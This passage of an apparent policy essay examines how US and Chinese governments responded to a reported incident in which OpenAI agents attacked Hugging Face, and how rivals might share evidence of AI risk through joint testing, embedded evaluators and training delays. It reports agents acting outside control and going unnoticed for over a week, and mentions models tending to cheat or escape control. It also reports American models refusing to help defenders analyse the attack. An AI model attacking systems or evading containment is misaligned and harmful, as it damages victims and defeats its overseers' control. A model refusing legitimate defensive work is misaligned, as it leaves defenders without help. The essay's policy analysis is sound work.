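That was one of the main disagreements afterwards. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some training and promised better safeguards, including "pacing capabilities when needed". But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers did not think better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. One of the three outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident might be the last major warning shot. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, concluded instead that everyone defending computer systems needed powerful AI without restrictions.

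The incident could also make a catastrophe seem less bad, since people stopped the agents and repaired the systems. But OpenAI did not discover what its agents were doing until more than a week after the attack began to develop, and stopping these agents does not show that people could contain a much more capable system.

### What Washington and Beijing did

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. Members of Congress proposed letting federal authorities halt AI models, and a bipartisan group proposed independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). When asked about new controls the following week, Trump said "I don't want to restrict", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking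 at AI Controls*.

The administration did finish a framework for testing advanced models before release, which Trump had ordered before the incident. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* lists rogue behaviour by AI models among the developments that made the administration rethink its hands-off policy. Testing before release is a real change, but it does not stop a company from training a more powerful model or using it internally, where the Hugging Face attack began.

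The incident gave American politicians a reason to control AI, but some senators worried that controls might help China. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used a Chinese model. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, cited this as evidence that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese AI. It also noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the administration suspended two Anthropic models in June.

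Xi Jinping spoke publicly about AI "loss of control" on 17 July, four days before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the incident is unlikely to explain his remarks. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of the risk specifically in connection with AI, but she doubts that Chinese leaders necessarily mean what AI safety researchers mean by control. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests that Chinese leaders began to pay more attention to safety as Chinese models approached the frontier, perhaps partly to show that China could lead internationally.

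Chinese media treated the incident both as a danger and as a Chinese success. A newspaper published by the Ministry of Science and Technology gave a fairly neutral account and asked how people could stop agents from jointly amplifying risks. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that a Chinese model had "saved the day", according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, though the model seems mainly to have helped investigate afterwards.

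The attack may have made September's incident channel more attractive to both governments, but they had agreed to hold talks on AI safety before the attack. Neither government limited the development of more capable AI, which fits Tan's argument that smaller disasters do not deter a race. However, the incident did too little damage to show how governments would react to one that killed people.

### Evidence that only one side has

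Evidence of danger may not help if a government keeps it secret. Suppose Washington privately learns that the risk is 30%, while Beijing still thinks it is 5%. Washington now needs to be only 26% confident that Beijing will pause in order to pause itself, but it races because it knows that Beijing has not seen the evidence and will probably race.

Beijing has to be able to check any evidence that Washington shares, because Aumann's objection to promises also applies to warnings. Even if the true risk were 5%, Washington would gain 9.5 points by frightening Beijing into stopping while the United States carried on.

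A government can easily dismiss a rival's findings, as China did with a British warning in November 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Britain of politicizing cybersecurity to suppress Chinese AI. The British warning accused China of wrongdoing, so Beijing might be more receptive to evidence of a danger that both countries face.

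American policy has made some of this evidence harder to share. In June 2026 the White House, citing national security, told the federal centre that tests advanced AI to stop publishing its evaluations (Mahasenan, 2026, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*). The White House also kept its testing framework private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents involving unreleased models.

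Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how an AI found a flaw in cryptography might persuade a rival that AI is dangerous but could also teach the rival to exploit the flaw. American officials shared the December discovery with Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Such sharing helps allies agree on the danger, but it is less likely to convince China, which would have to trust two governments that already work closely together.

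The Hugging Face incident produced much better shared evidence. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports in both Chinese and English, and the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology drew on both reports. Washington can see that Chinese officials have access to the findings, and Beijing can see that Washington knows this. But neither government can infer from this that the other believes the findings or draws the same conclusion from them.

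### How rivals could establish a finding together

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. Many countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it. Joint assessments like this can help establish common knowledge.

The International AI Safety Report has to rely mostly on published research, so it cannot settle disputes about models that companies keep secret. It also describes disagreement among experts about loss of control, and does not give one probability that governments could compare with their risk thresholds. The United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026. A foreign government could take this to mean that the United States did not accept the findings, even if American officials privately agreed with them.

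Joint testing could provide stronger evidence, because if American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests on the same model, neither side would have to take the other's word for the result. Governments would probably refuse to give a rival access to their best models, since testers might learn how to copy or attack them, but the scientists could start with models anyone can download. These tests could not measure the danger from a secret frontier model, but they could show whether scientists from both countries saw the same tendency to cheat or escape control as models became more capable.

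If the two countries exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, each could run the same tests on its own secret models but would still have to trust the other's report of the results. They may also struggle to agree on what to test. A commentary channel run by China's state broadcaster argued in August that American companies were presenting commercial competition as a safety issue, and called for a scientific definition of safety threats that both sides could accept. ChinaTalk takes this as a sign that Beijing will not adopt a definition borrowed entirely from the West. Rendall and colleagues warn that existing assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two honest teams could disagree.

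Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company for an extended period. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. Because embedded evaluators are present before an incident, they can see more than investigators who arrive afterwards. They could also notice whether a company had stopped a training project, which would help a rival state decide whether a pause was genuine.

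The Hugging Face investigation shows why a foreign government might still be sceptical. OpenAI decided which period the investigators would study and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about the text. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of American air-crash investigators.

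Most of these evaluators are also American, which is a problem for Beijing. Evaluators from both countries, or from a third country that both trusted, would be more convincing. But the companies would have to let foreigners see valuable secrets, so such teams might have to begin with a narrow task, such as confirming that a particular data centre was not training a new model.

### Anthropic's delay as a signal

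On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training. Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment while smaller-scale research continued, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse.

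The delay was probably too short to work as a costly signal. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Three days is less than 2% of the six-month lead in Gan's example. A company determined to win could easily give up that much, especially if better security made its work harder to steal.

The same estimate is more encouraging as evidence about speed. If a company can delay a major training project by six weeks and lose only a few days of progress, its rivals gain little by refusing to do the same. But the estimate is a forecast from a model, and the loss is small partly because other research continues during the delay. A delay that stopped that research too would postpone dangerous capabilities longer and be a stronger signal.

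This may not reassure a foreign state, because Anthropic does not decide American policy and its competitors can keep training while it waits. Its payoffs also differ from a government's, since a company may delay to avoid lawsuits, reassure customers or protect its reputation. Chinese officials may be particularly sceptical. The state broadcaster's commentary in August had portrayed Anthropic as a tool of Washington's AI arms race, and anyone who believed that could see the delay as an attempt to protect the American lead.

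Withholding a model from the public is also ambiguous. It costs a company sales, but the company can still use the model to speed up its own research. From outside, a developer that holds back a dangerous model may look much like one that is racing in secret.

A company's restraint can be evidence about the danger. Anthropic's staff have seen unreleased models that foreign officials have not. A company that gave up a great deal of money because of what it had seen would be more believable than one that only issued a warning. A short delay not prompted by any incident is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if several competing companies stopped for months and let outsiders examine their reasons.

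Beijing would have to look at the American government to judge what the United States would do. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June showed that Washington can make a company withdraw a product, so it might be able to enforce a pause. It did not show that Washington would accept losing its lead. Washington would give much better evidence of that by ordering every American company to delay frontier training long enough to shrink the lead, and letting foreign inspectors confirm the delay, because a government that intended to race would have a strong reason not to issue such an order.
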